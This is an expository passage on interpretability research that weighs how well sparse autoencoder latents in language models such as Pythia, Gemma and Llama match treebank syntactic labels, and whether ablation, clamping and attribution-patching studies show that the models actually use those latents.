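The group of latents for adjectives overlaps most with nouns, adverbs and proper nouns. Bondielli and colleagues attribute this partly to nouns used as modifiers. In "the dinner guests", UD tags "dinner" as a noun, although it modifies "guests" much as "hungry" would. A latent for words that modify nouns would be active on both "dinner" and "hungry", so it would match neither tag exactly.

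A left-to-right model processes "dinner" before "guests" in "the dinner guests". Its activations on "dinner" are therefore the same as in "the dinner was cold", as long as the preceding text is the same, and an adjective latent that is active on "dinner" in one case must be active in both. The activation may reflect how often "dinner" modifies other nouns, or that adjectives also follow "the". To test the first explanation, a researcher could check whether adjective latents are more active on nouns that often modify other nouns, regardless of each noun's role in the particular sentence.

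The classifier makes about as many false positives as false negatives on adjectives, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.84, and on proper nouns, where both figures are 0.83. On interjections it makes far more false positives than false negatives, with a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.89. Bondielli and colleagues point out that annotators tag words such as "like", "well" and "God" as interjections when speakers use them that way, although these words also have other uses.

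"Like" can involve all three causes. The counts in Universal Dependencies' English guidelines include 212 uses as a verb, 210 as an adposition, 106 as a subordinating conjunction and 27 as an interjection. The words before "like" usually show whether it is a verb. In "they look like", only the words that follow show whether it is an adposition or a conjunction. In casual speech, it can be hard to tell whether "like" is an interjection. A single F1 score for any of these tags combines all three kinds of error.

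### Latents for two readings at once

If the text so far allows two structures, a good language model might represent both. Hanna and Mueller tested this with garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure but turn out to have another. "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, making "the bill" the object of "signed", or with "was", making it the subject of the main clause. Similarly, "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was too long".

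Hanna and Mueller began with 72 sentences of three types, 24 of each, and wrote two unambiguous versions of each sentence. For example, "rejected" needs an object, so in "After the politician rejected the bill", "the bill" must be that object. If "arrived" replaces "rejected", "the bill" must be the subject of the next clause, because "arrived" takes no object. They compared the probability of a comma or full stop, which fits the object reading, with that of "was", which fits the subject reading. In both Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B, the object reading was more probable after "signed" and the subject reading after "knew". Hanna and Mueller dropped the third type, such as "The woman brought the mail", because both continuations they measured had low probabilities.

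Hanna and Mueller then searched for the latents that influenced the choice. Setting each latent to zero in turn and measuring the change would be exact but slow, so they estimated each effect by multiplying the latent's activation by the average rate at which the preference changed as that activation rose from zero. The latents with the largest effects, and the links between them, are called a circuit. They labelled all of these latents by hand because they found language models poor at describing syntactic ones.

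Most of the latents in Pythia's circuits were word detectors in the earliest layers, including one for "the". Later layers had latents for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses, but these did not match UD's categories exactly. One was active mainly on objects and on nouns in prepositional phrases, which have different relations in UD. Hanna and Mueller suggest that it may reflect something like the accusative case.

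The clause-end latent shows why later context matters for scoring. It was active wherever the text so far allowed a subordinate clause to end. After "signed the bill", activation is reasonable even if the rest of the sentence puts "the bill" in the main clause. A treebank records only where the clause actually ended, so scoring against it would count this activation as an error. It would also count either the subject latent or the object latent as wrong whenever both were active on "bill".

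Hanna and Mueller found that latents for both readings were active on the ambiguous sentences. Average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, and over half of the latents for each reading were active. This finding follows partly from the method, since a latent that was never active would have an estimated effect of zero and could not enter the circuit. The share above one half is more informative, because if over half of each group is active on average, both groups must be active together on at least some sentences.

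They also trained a probe on the Penn Treebank to predict the dependency link between the verb and the final noun. The probe worked poorly in the last layer. In every other layer, it gave some probability to both readings, but it usually did so for the unambiguous versions too, so this is only weak evidence that the model represented both readings at once. The probe relied on many of the same latents as the circuit. In layers 3 and 4 of Pythia, 35% to 45% of the circuit's latents were among those most important to the probe.

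### What happened when they changed the latents

Hanna and Mueller next clamped groups of latents, fixing their activations at chosen values. At "signed", they set the clause-end latents to 2.0. At "bill", they set the subject latents to 2.0 and the object and clause-end latents to zero. Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. For the "knew" sentences, they turned on the object latents and turned off the subject latents and the latents for verbs that introduce a clause. This reversed the preference in the other direction. Clamping equal numbers of random latents had no such effect.

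The result also held on a larger set of 7,952 sentences like the "signed" example and 7,948 like the "knew" example. The labels "subject" and "object" therefore predicted how the latents would affect Pythia's output on sentences not used to find them. However, the value of 2.0 is several times the average activation, so ordinary changes in these latents may have a smaller effect. Clamping other latents from the same circuits would be a stricter control, since random latents probably have nothing to do with the choice.

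The results for Gemma were less clear. Clamping reversed its preference on both the "signed" and the "knew" sentences. On the "knew" sentences, however, the probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to only 0.004, while that of "was" fell to one in a billion. Hanna and Mueller note that other continuations had probably become more likely than either. The intervention may have disrupted the prediction more than it switched the model to the other reading.

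The circuits are also incomplete. Hanna and Mueller measured their faithfulness by comparing the preference for one reading under three conditions: the full model, the circuit alone, and all latents set to zero. If $m$ is the strength of the preference, faithfulness is the average over sentences of

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

A circuit that fully explained the preference would have a value of 1.

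| Model | Sentences | Latents in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "signed" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | "knew" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "signed" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | "knew" | 179 | 0.07 |

A value of 0.20 means the circuit reproduces only a fifth of the preference. The value of 3.48 means it produces a preference about three and a half times as strong as the full model's, probably because it omits many latents that reduce the preference. These scores also overstate what the circuit does on its own, because the calculation kept every latent in the earliest layers, including those outside the circuit. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of latents for Pythia and over a thousand for Gemma, too many to label by hand. The experiments therefore identify some latents that affect the choice but do not explain most of how the models make it.

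### Later studies of ambiguous sentences

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give a reason to expect a model to keep several readings open. The best prediction of the next word $w$ averages over every possible parse $s$ of the text so far:

$$P(w \mid \text{text}) = \sum_s P(w \mid s, \text{text})\,P(s \mid \text{text})$$

A model that considered only the more likely reading of "signed the bill" would give too little probability to "was". Timkey and colleagues cite Hanna and Mueller as evidence that language models represent several parses, but their own experiments used models with explicit parse trees, which let them vary the number of parses from 1 to 1,000. Fewer parses made unexpected continuations more surprising, but not nearly enough to match how much people slow down on them. The study did not examine latents, so it does not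 test what Hanna and Mueller found inside Pythia.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does use dictionaries. It argues that ordinary sparse autoencoders treat the tokens of a text as independent, and it introduces an alternative that splits each activation vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and the remainder. On Gemma 2 2B, it compares 50 garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", with 50 controls, such as "The sailors man the boat". The word "man" is a verb in both examples.

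For an ordinary dictionary, the similarity between the latents at "man" and those at the subject or object changed a lot between the two kinds of sentence, while for the predictable part this similarity hardly changed. Grouping tokens by similarity also gave the misleading structure for the ordinary dictionary and the correct one for the predictable part. Lubana and colleagues conclude that their method recovers the right parse.

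The results show a difference between the methods, but the conclusion about parsing is too strong. At "man", the model's input doesn't yet include the next words, which could be "the boat" or "slept", so nothing computed from its activations there can identify "man" as a verb for certain. Evidence for the correct parse has to come from later tokens. The predictable part might also be stable because it changes slowly and responds less to individual words. Adding sentences that begin "The old man" and use "man" as a noun would help separate these explanations.

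### Scoring at a later token

One remedy is to wait until enough text has appeared to determine the label. The character-model study did this within words, and its tagger's accuracy was 87.06% at the last letter, compared with 78.85% averaged over all the letters of a word. Over the course of "youngsters", for example, the tagger's prediction changed from pronoun ("you") to adjective ("young") to noun.

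Testing for the tag after the word has ended is harder. In "after the host pours", the tag of "after" becomes clear at "pours", but an ordinary verb latent would also be active there. That latent would distinguish this phrase from "after the meal" without encoding anything about "after". It would be better to compare "pours" in a subordinate clause with "pours" in a main clause, with similar words before it. This would test for a latent that marks subordinate clauses, which is a different label from the tag of "after".

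It is also unclear whether models store the resolved structure in a latent. Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", followed by questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" It answered 83.3% of questions correctly for the "knew" type and 70.9% for the "signed" type, compared with 50% for guessing. But the latents that influenced its answers barely overlapped with the circuits for the ambiguous sentences. Many had nothing to do with syntax and just promoted "yes" or "no". No study seems to have scored latents at later tokens against treebank labels.

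### Probabilities as labels

Another option is to replace the gold label with the probability of each tag given only the text so far. In the example with 100 texts, "after" would be labeled 0.6 for preposition. The scoring method would also have to change, because the expected F1 would still be 0.75 if only the labels changed.

One suitable measure is squared error. A probe with a single latent turns its activation into a probability $q$. If the true probability is $p$, the expected squared error is

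$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The $p(1-p)$ term comes from the missing later words, so no latent can reduce it. A better latent could avoid the error in the other term. With $p = 0.6$, the unavoidable error is 0.24. A probe that always output 0.6 would add nothing to this, while one that always output 1 would add 0.16. Unlike F1, this measure would not penalise a latent for uncertainty in the text.

A treebank can't supply these probabilities directly, since long sentence beginnings almost never recur in it. In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) trained a parser that could help. It reads the beginning of a sentence, with the remaining words hidden, and gives a probability for every possible dependency tree. Changes in these probabilities predicted human reading times on garden-path sentences better than the predictability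 of the words did. The paper does not compare the probabilities with latents.

The parser would need changes for that purpose. It scores links between words, so it would have to predict tags too. It also receives the number of remaining words as input, to match experiments in which readers see a dash for each hidden word. A language model doesn't have this information. In "The guests drink after", a count of two remaining words would make "the meal" more likely than "the host pours", so the parser's probabilities could reflect information that no latent could.

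Researchers could instead sample many continuations of each beginning from the language model and tag them automatically. The share in which "after" is a preposition would estimate the probability the model assigns to that role. If a latent tracked this probability but not the real frequencies in text, the mismatch would come from the model's predictions rather than the dictionary.

### Separate scores and groups of latents

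A simpler remedy is to report results separately for words with one possible tag, words that earlier text disambiguates, and words that depend on later text. Hanna and Mueller's unambiguous versions do something similar for a few constructions. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that their test sentences cover too little lexical ambiguity, and they suggest larger controlled sets. Dividing GUM this way would still require deciding which words earlier text disambiguates. That decision could be based on the probabilities described above, for example by treating a tag as decided once it is at least 95% likely.

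Researchers have tried labelling groups of latents, with mixed results. Hanna and Mueller's groups for subjects and objects changed the output as expected. The groups that Bondielli and colleagues selected cover nearly all the words with a given tag but are also active on many others. A group can help with "drink" if some of its latents respond to the noun in different contexts. Groups may also be necessary for grammatical roles if models bind words to their roles, as Zhang and McCoy propose.

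How the latents are combined matters as much as which ones belong to the group. If a group counts as active whenever any member is active, one detector for the word "drink" makes the noun group active even when "drink" is a verb. A rule that also required the verb group to be less active could separate the two uses. Neither rule would help with "after", because every latent in both groups has the same activation on that word whether "the meal" or "the host pours" comes next.

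## Whether the model uses the latents that match a label

Suppose a latent is active on every plural noun and on nothing else. Its precision and recall are perfect, so information about number is present in the model's activations. The model might use this latent to predict "are" rather than "is", or it might predict the verb from other information alone. The match with the treebank would be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to change the latent and see whether the model's output changes.

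### Information that is present but unused

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on ordinary probes in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, a model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical label from the vectors that feed BERT's word-prediction layer, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

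| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | Same number of random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

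BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did, so BERT was using that information or something closely tied to it. Removing phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, although a probe could predict them well. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer needed them. The result for dependency relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. A follow-up, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), uses methods that remove only 41 directions for the same labels.

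Probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with importance across the six properties tested. Six is a small sample, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2, found by removing attention heads instead of directions.

Even the positive result for part of speech does not show that the model uses any individual latent, because it concerns hundreds of directions together and a latent has only one. A model could depend on part-of-speech information as a whole without using the latent that best matches "noun".

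### Three ways to change a latent

Ablation sets a latent to zero. A dictionary never reconstructs an activation vector perfectly, so replacing the vector with a reconstruction would change the output even if the latent did nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) avoids this by adding the original reconstruction error back. The only change to the activation vector **x** is then the loss of one latent's contribution:

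$$\mathbf{x} \rightarrow \mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's activation and $\mathbf{v}_i$ its decoder direction. The same study compares each set of ablated latents with other latents that are active about as often and as strongly, because removing almost anything from a network can have some effect.

Clamping fixes a latent at a chosen value. Hanna and Mueller used it on the garden-path sentences. It can show that the model responds to a direction, but the latent may never reach the chosen value on real text.

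Swapping avoids unnatural values by using two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher runs the first sentence but gives the latent the activation it has in the second. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measure the result with the model's preference for "is" over "are", expressed as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If this preference is $G_1$ for the first sentence, $G_2$ for the second, and $G_{swap}$ for the first sentence after the swap, then

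$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_1 - G_{swap}}{G_1 - G_2}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{G_1 - G_{avg}}{G_1}$$

$G_{avg}$ is the preference after replacing the activation with its average over many sentences. Suppose $G_1$ is 3 and $G_2$ is −3. If swapping a latent lowers the preference to 1.5, its sufficiency is 0.25, so it accounts for a quarter of the effect of changing the noun. If replacing the latent with its average lowers the preference only to 2.7, its necessity is 0.1.

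### Attribution patching

A dictionary has too many latents to swap each one in turn at every token. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore estimate the effects. The quantity they want is the indirect effect of a latent's activation $a$ on some measure $m$ of the output:

$$IE = m(x_{clean} \mid do(a = a_{patch})) - m(x_{clean})$$

In one of their examples, $x_{clean}$ is "The teacher", the other sentence is "The teachers", and $m$ is the model's preference for "are" over "is". The *do* notation means that the researcher sets $a$ by hand to $a_{patch}$, its value in the other sentence, and leaves the input alone. Attribution patching replaces this with

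$$\widehat{IE} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{clean}} (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

The derivative is the rate at which $m$ changes for small changes in $a$. Multiplying it by the full change in $a$ gives an estimate that assumes this rate stays constant. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every latent at once.

The estimate fails when the relationship between the latent's activation and $m$ is not linear. Suppose a latent's activation is 0 on "teacher" and 4 on "teachers". Activations up to 1 have no effect on later layers, and each additional unit above 1 raises $m$ by 0.3. The true effect is 0.9, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the slope at ten evenly spaced points between the two activations. Here the points are 0.4, 0.8, and so on up to 4. Eight of them are above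 1, so the average slope is 0.24 and the estimate is 0.96.

Marks and colleagues found that the one-slope estimate was accurate for most latents in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, but too low in the earliest layers. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) report that a search by slope found only one of three plural-noun latents in one set of sentences, although all three affected the verb when the researchers changed them fully. The search also missed important latents in the first layer of two larger models.

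A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a latent. *RelP* (2025) presents a variant that computes the slopes on a simplified, locally linear version of the network. Yao and colleagues use this variant only to suggest candidates, which they then test by intervention.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues applied their method to four kinds of sentence in which Pythia-70M has to choose a singular or plural verb. In some, such as "The secretaries near the cars", another noun separates the subject from the verb. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favours the dictionary, because each error term is a whole vector, while a neuron's activation is a single number. More persuasively, ablating only a few of the selected latents eliminated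 the preference, even with every error term left in place, whereas the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

They then examined a circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". It contained 86 latents and error terms and reproduced about a fifth of the preference. Some latents detected the number of the main subject, others detected the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, and others promoted singular or plural verbs.

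The verb-promoting latents show how a treebank search could miss a latent that the model uses. A latent that promotes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" has to be active by the time the model reaches "cabinet", which a treebank labels as a singular noun. This latent might look like noise if we score it against the labels of the words on which it is active, so it would be better to score it against the label of the next word.

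A latent's importance may also change while its label stays the same. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1b through training and found that it had learned subject-verb agreement after about 2,000 of 143,000 steps. They then counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject were needed to reach 50% on both sufficiency and necessity. The count was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The attention head that carried grammatical number to the verb also changed. In the final model, 18 neurons and one attention head captured the main route. These are neurons rather than latents, but a latent could similarly match "plural" throughout training and affect the verb for only part of it.

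### Number, gender and tense in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison of latents with morphological labels. They used Universal Dependencies treebanks in 23 languages and two models: Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for those 23 languages. They trained a dictionary for the middle layer of each model. For every combination of language and concept, such as gender in French, they also trained a linear probe on the sum of a sentence's activation vectors.

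The researchers then used attribution patching to rank the latents by their effect on each probe, and kept the top 32 for each concept and language. These sets overlapped by up to 50% between languages, measured as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. At 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

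Ablating every latent shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average performance in Llama-3-8B to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those latents lowered it to 64%. Most of the information the probes used therefore came from a small set of latents common to many languages.

Some latents matched more than one label. Pairs of values, such as "masculine" and "past", shared 13.9% of their latents on average, but "masculine" and "singular" shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that words like French "il" express both. The probes may have increased the overlap because they received whole sentences, so a latent active on one word could help predict another word's label.

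The ablations don't show that either model uses these latents, because they measure only the output of a probe. The probe reads the same layer as the dictionary, so the later half of the model plays no part in the result. If the probe's weights are **w**, ablating latent $i$ throughout a sentence changes the probe's score by

$$-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)\sum_t f_i(t)$$

where the sum runs over the tokens. A latent ranks highly if it is active in the sentence and its direction agrees with the probe's weights, whether or not anything else in the network responds to it.

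Brinkmann and colleagues tested the model itself with a translation task in English, French, German and Turkish. For each of three concepts (number, tense and gender), they picked one shared latent whose activations were easy to interpret. They clamped it to a multiple of its highest observed activation while the model wrote a translation. They then ran the translations written with and without clamping through the unmodified model and checked whether the probe labelled them differently. Each setting had 64 examples.

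Clamping one latent was often enough to change the label, for example from present to past tense, and rarely changed the labels for other concepts. For some concepts, though, one latent was often not enough. The probe still assigns the labels in this experiment, but they can change only if the model writes different text. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of an effect on the model than the ablations are.

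These interventions are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on the latents, because the researchers chose the latents by hand, pushed them beyond their usual range and selected the multiple that worked best. On more natural sentences, some interventions failed and some produced broken text. Brinkmann and colleagues also mention in passing, without counts, that some latents with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on what the model wrote. This is direct evidence that a latent can carry a label's information and have little influence on the output.

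### Which plural latents affect the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov tested separately whether latents match a label and whether the model uses them. They trained dictionaries for Pythia-70m and first looked for latents that distinguish singular from plural, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog ...". They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random activation from one group exceeds a random one from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. Cliff's delta equals 2 × AUC − 1, so their cut-off of 0.7 corresponds to an AUC of 0.85.

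The researchers then tested whether the latents that passed had a causal effect. They swapped each latent's activation between the two sentences and calculated how much of the difference in verb preference the swap explained, using Yao and colleagues' formula for sufficiency. They kept latents that explained more than 0.2 of the difference in at least one direction. They measured verb preference by combining 367 pairs of verb forms, because a latent that affects only "has" and "have" might relate to the perfect tense rather than grammatical number.

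They report that some of the latents that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m have no effect on the verb, but they don't say how many. These latents would get the label "plural noun" from a treebank even though they don't contribute to the behaviour most closely associated with that label.

The table shows the strongest latent in the first layer (the embeddings) of each of three models. The first number in each cell is the effect of giving a plural noun the latent's singular value, and the second is the effect of the reverse swap.

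| Model | "The men that the dog sees" | "The men in the park" | Subject inside a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

These are large effects for single latents, so the model clearly uses some of the latents that match a label. However, the effects overlap. In Pythia-70m, eight latents passed the causal test on the first kind of sentence, and their effects in the plural-to-singular direction add up to 3.6. If they were independent, swapping all eight would change the verb preference more than three times as much as changing the noun itself. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that many of their latents are partly redundant, because the directions are not at right angles. The latents also divide plural nouns by meaning. One is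 most active on words for people, such as "women" and "teachers", and another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks".

Nearly all the number latents found in the first layer were for plurals, with only one for singulars across the three models. The models seem to treat singular as the default and mark only plurals. Universal Dependencies has a label for each, so a search for a latent that matches "singular" could fail even though the model distinguishes the two.

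Clamping a latent is not enough to show what the model normally uses it for. Clamping one latent near the end of Pythia-70m to a high value on the last word of sentences like "The man that the dog sees" made the model strongly favour plural verbs. On unmodified sentences, however, the latent's activation depended on the number of "dog", not "man", so the model was not using it to make the next verb agree with the main subject.

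The second latent helps with agreement by promoting plural verbs, but only when other words separate the subject from the verb. When the main subject is plural, the latent is active on every word of a following relative clause, which can cause mistakes. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, and removing the latent made the model favour singular verbs more.

The study also shows why random controls matter. Solinsky and Pakhomov ablated latents one at a time in a dictionary for part of an attention head that carries number information from subject to verb. About 11.0% of the latents more than halved the flow of that information, but so did 11.6% of random directions, and the researchers abandoned that dictionary.

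### Latents for single words

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tests a simpler type of latent on a much larger scale. Each latent responds to one word and its variants, so there is little doubt about its label. The researchers ablated such latents in 208 layers across seven combinations of model and dictionary, and measured the change in the word's logit, the score from which the model computes the word's probability. The controls were latents from the same dictionary with similar average activations. In 178 of the 208 layers, ablating the single-word latents lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls.

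The median drop was 0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B, which reduces the word's odds by about 31%. In the other six combinations, most latents had a statistically detectable but very small effect on their own word. The median drops there were between 0.002 and 0.027, which reduce the word's odds by less than 3%.

The measure is also poorly suited to grammar. It uses the tokens on which the latent is active, so for a latent that responds to "the", it records how likely the model is to produce a second "the" right after the first. A determiner latent would be more useful for predicting that a noun or adjective comes next. Ablating it could make nouns less likely without changing the logit of "the", or lower that logit without affecting any grammatical prediction.

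The effect of an ablation depends on the dictionary as well as the model. After ablating a latent, the researchers checked whether its word's rank among the model's candidate words, read out at the same layer, stayed within twice its original value. It did for 96% to 98% of latents in the Llama dictionaries, but for only 62% to 71% in the Gemma 2 dictionaries. The researchers also compared two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B by matching latents for the same word and counting how many later layers each ablation disrupted. The counts differed by at most two layers for 93% of pairs for code and mathematical terms, but for only 29% of pairs for function words.

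Most closed classes consist mainly of function words, so this result is directly relevant to labels such as "determiner" and "conjunction". Removing a latent for "the" might matter in one dictionary but not in another, where several latents do the same job and can replace one another. Sparsity seems to be part of the reason, since each latent carries more of the information when fewer are active. In TopK dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average drop in the logit was 0.152 with 25 active latents per token and 0.036 with 100.

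### What a label can claim

A match with a treebank is enough to describe a latent as "active on plural nouns", but calling it "the latent that the model uses for plurals" is a claim about behaviour and needs support from an intervention. Even then, the claim should name the behaviour and the construction, as in "this latent promotes plural verbs when a clause separates them from the subject". The weak effects Menon and colleagues found in artificial languages suggest that the distinction between matching a label and being used by the model matters for parts of speech too.

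A latent with no effect on verbs may still matter in untested contexts. A plural noun also makes later pronouns such as "they" or "themselves" more likely, and a latent for groups of people might help the model choose "who" over "which". The construction-specific latent in Pythia-70m supports this possibility, since a test using only adjacent subjects and verbs would have missed its effect.

A latent can also seem unimportant because other latents carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a network designed to have readable units, some of which distinguish function words from content words. Ablating one of these units hardly changed the network's predictions, but removing the direction they shared increased the prediction error 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. These are units of the network itself, but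 the same could happen with latents. Researchers should therefore also ablate groups of similar latents and their common direction before concluding that a model ignores them.

However, this reply could be used to dismiss any negative result for any latent, because there is always another context to try. It is testable only if it predicts where the latent should matter or if the test covers a wide range of text. Such a test could ablate the latent wherever it is active and compare the model's probabilities for every possible next word before and after the ablation.

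*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measures latents' effect on the output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For latents that the study judged to have a coherent token-level meaning, the median divergence was between 0.02 and 0.38, depending on the model and layer. For control latents active at the same position, with decoder directions of similar length, it was between 0.0001 and 0.005. Many interpretable latents therefore affect the output, but the study did not use grammatical labels to find them, so the result may not hold for latents that match treebank labels.

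A treebank could make this broader test more informative, because a researcher who ablated a plural latent throughout it could group the changes by the part of speech and grammatical relation of the next word. Large changes before pronouns but not before verbs would reveal a use that the agreement test had missed. The researcher should look at the largest changes as well as the average, because ablating a latent that matters only in one rare construction would have almost no effect on the average.
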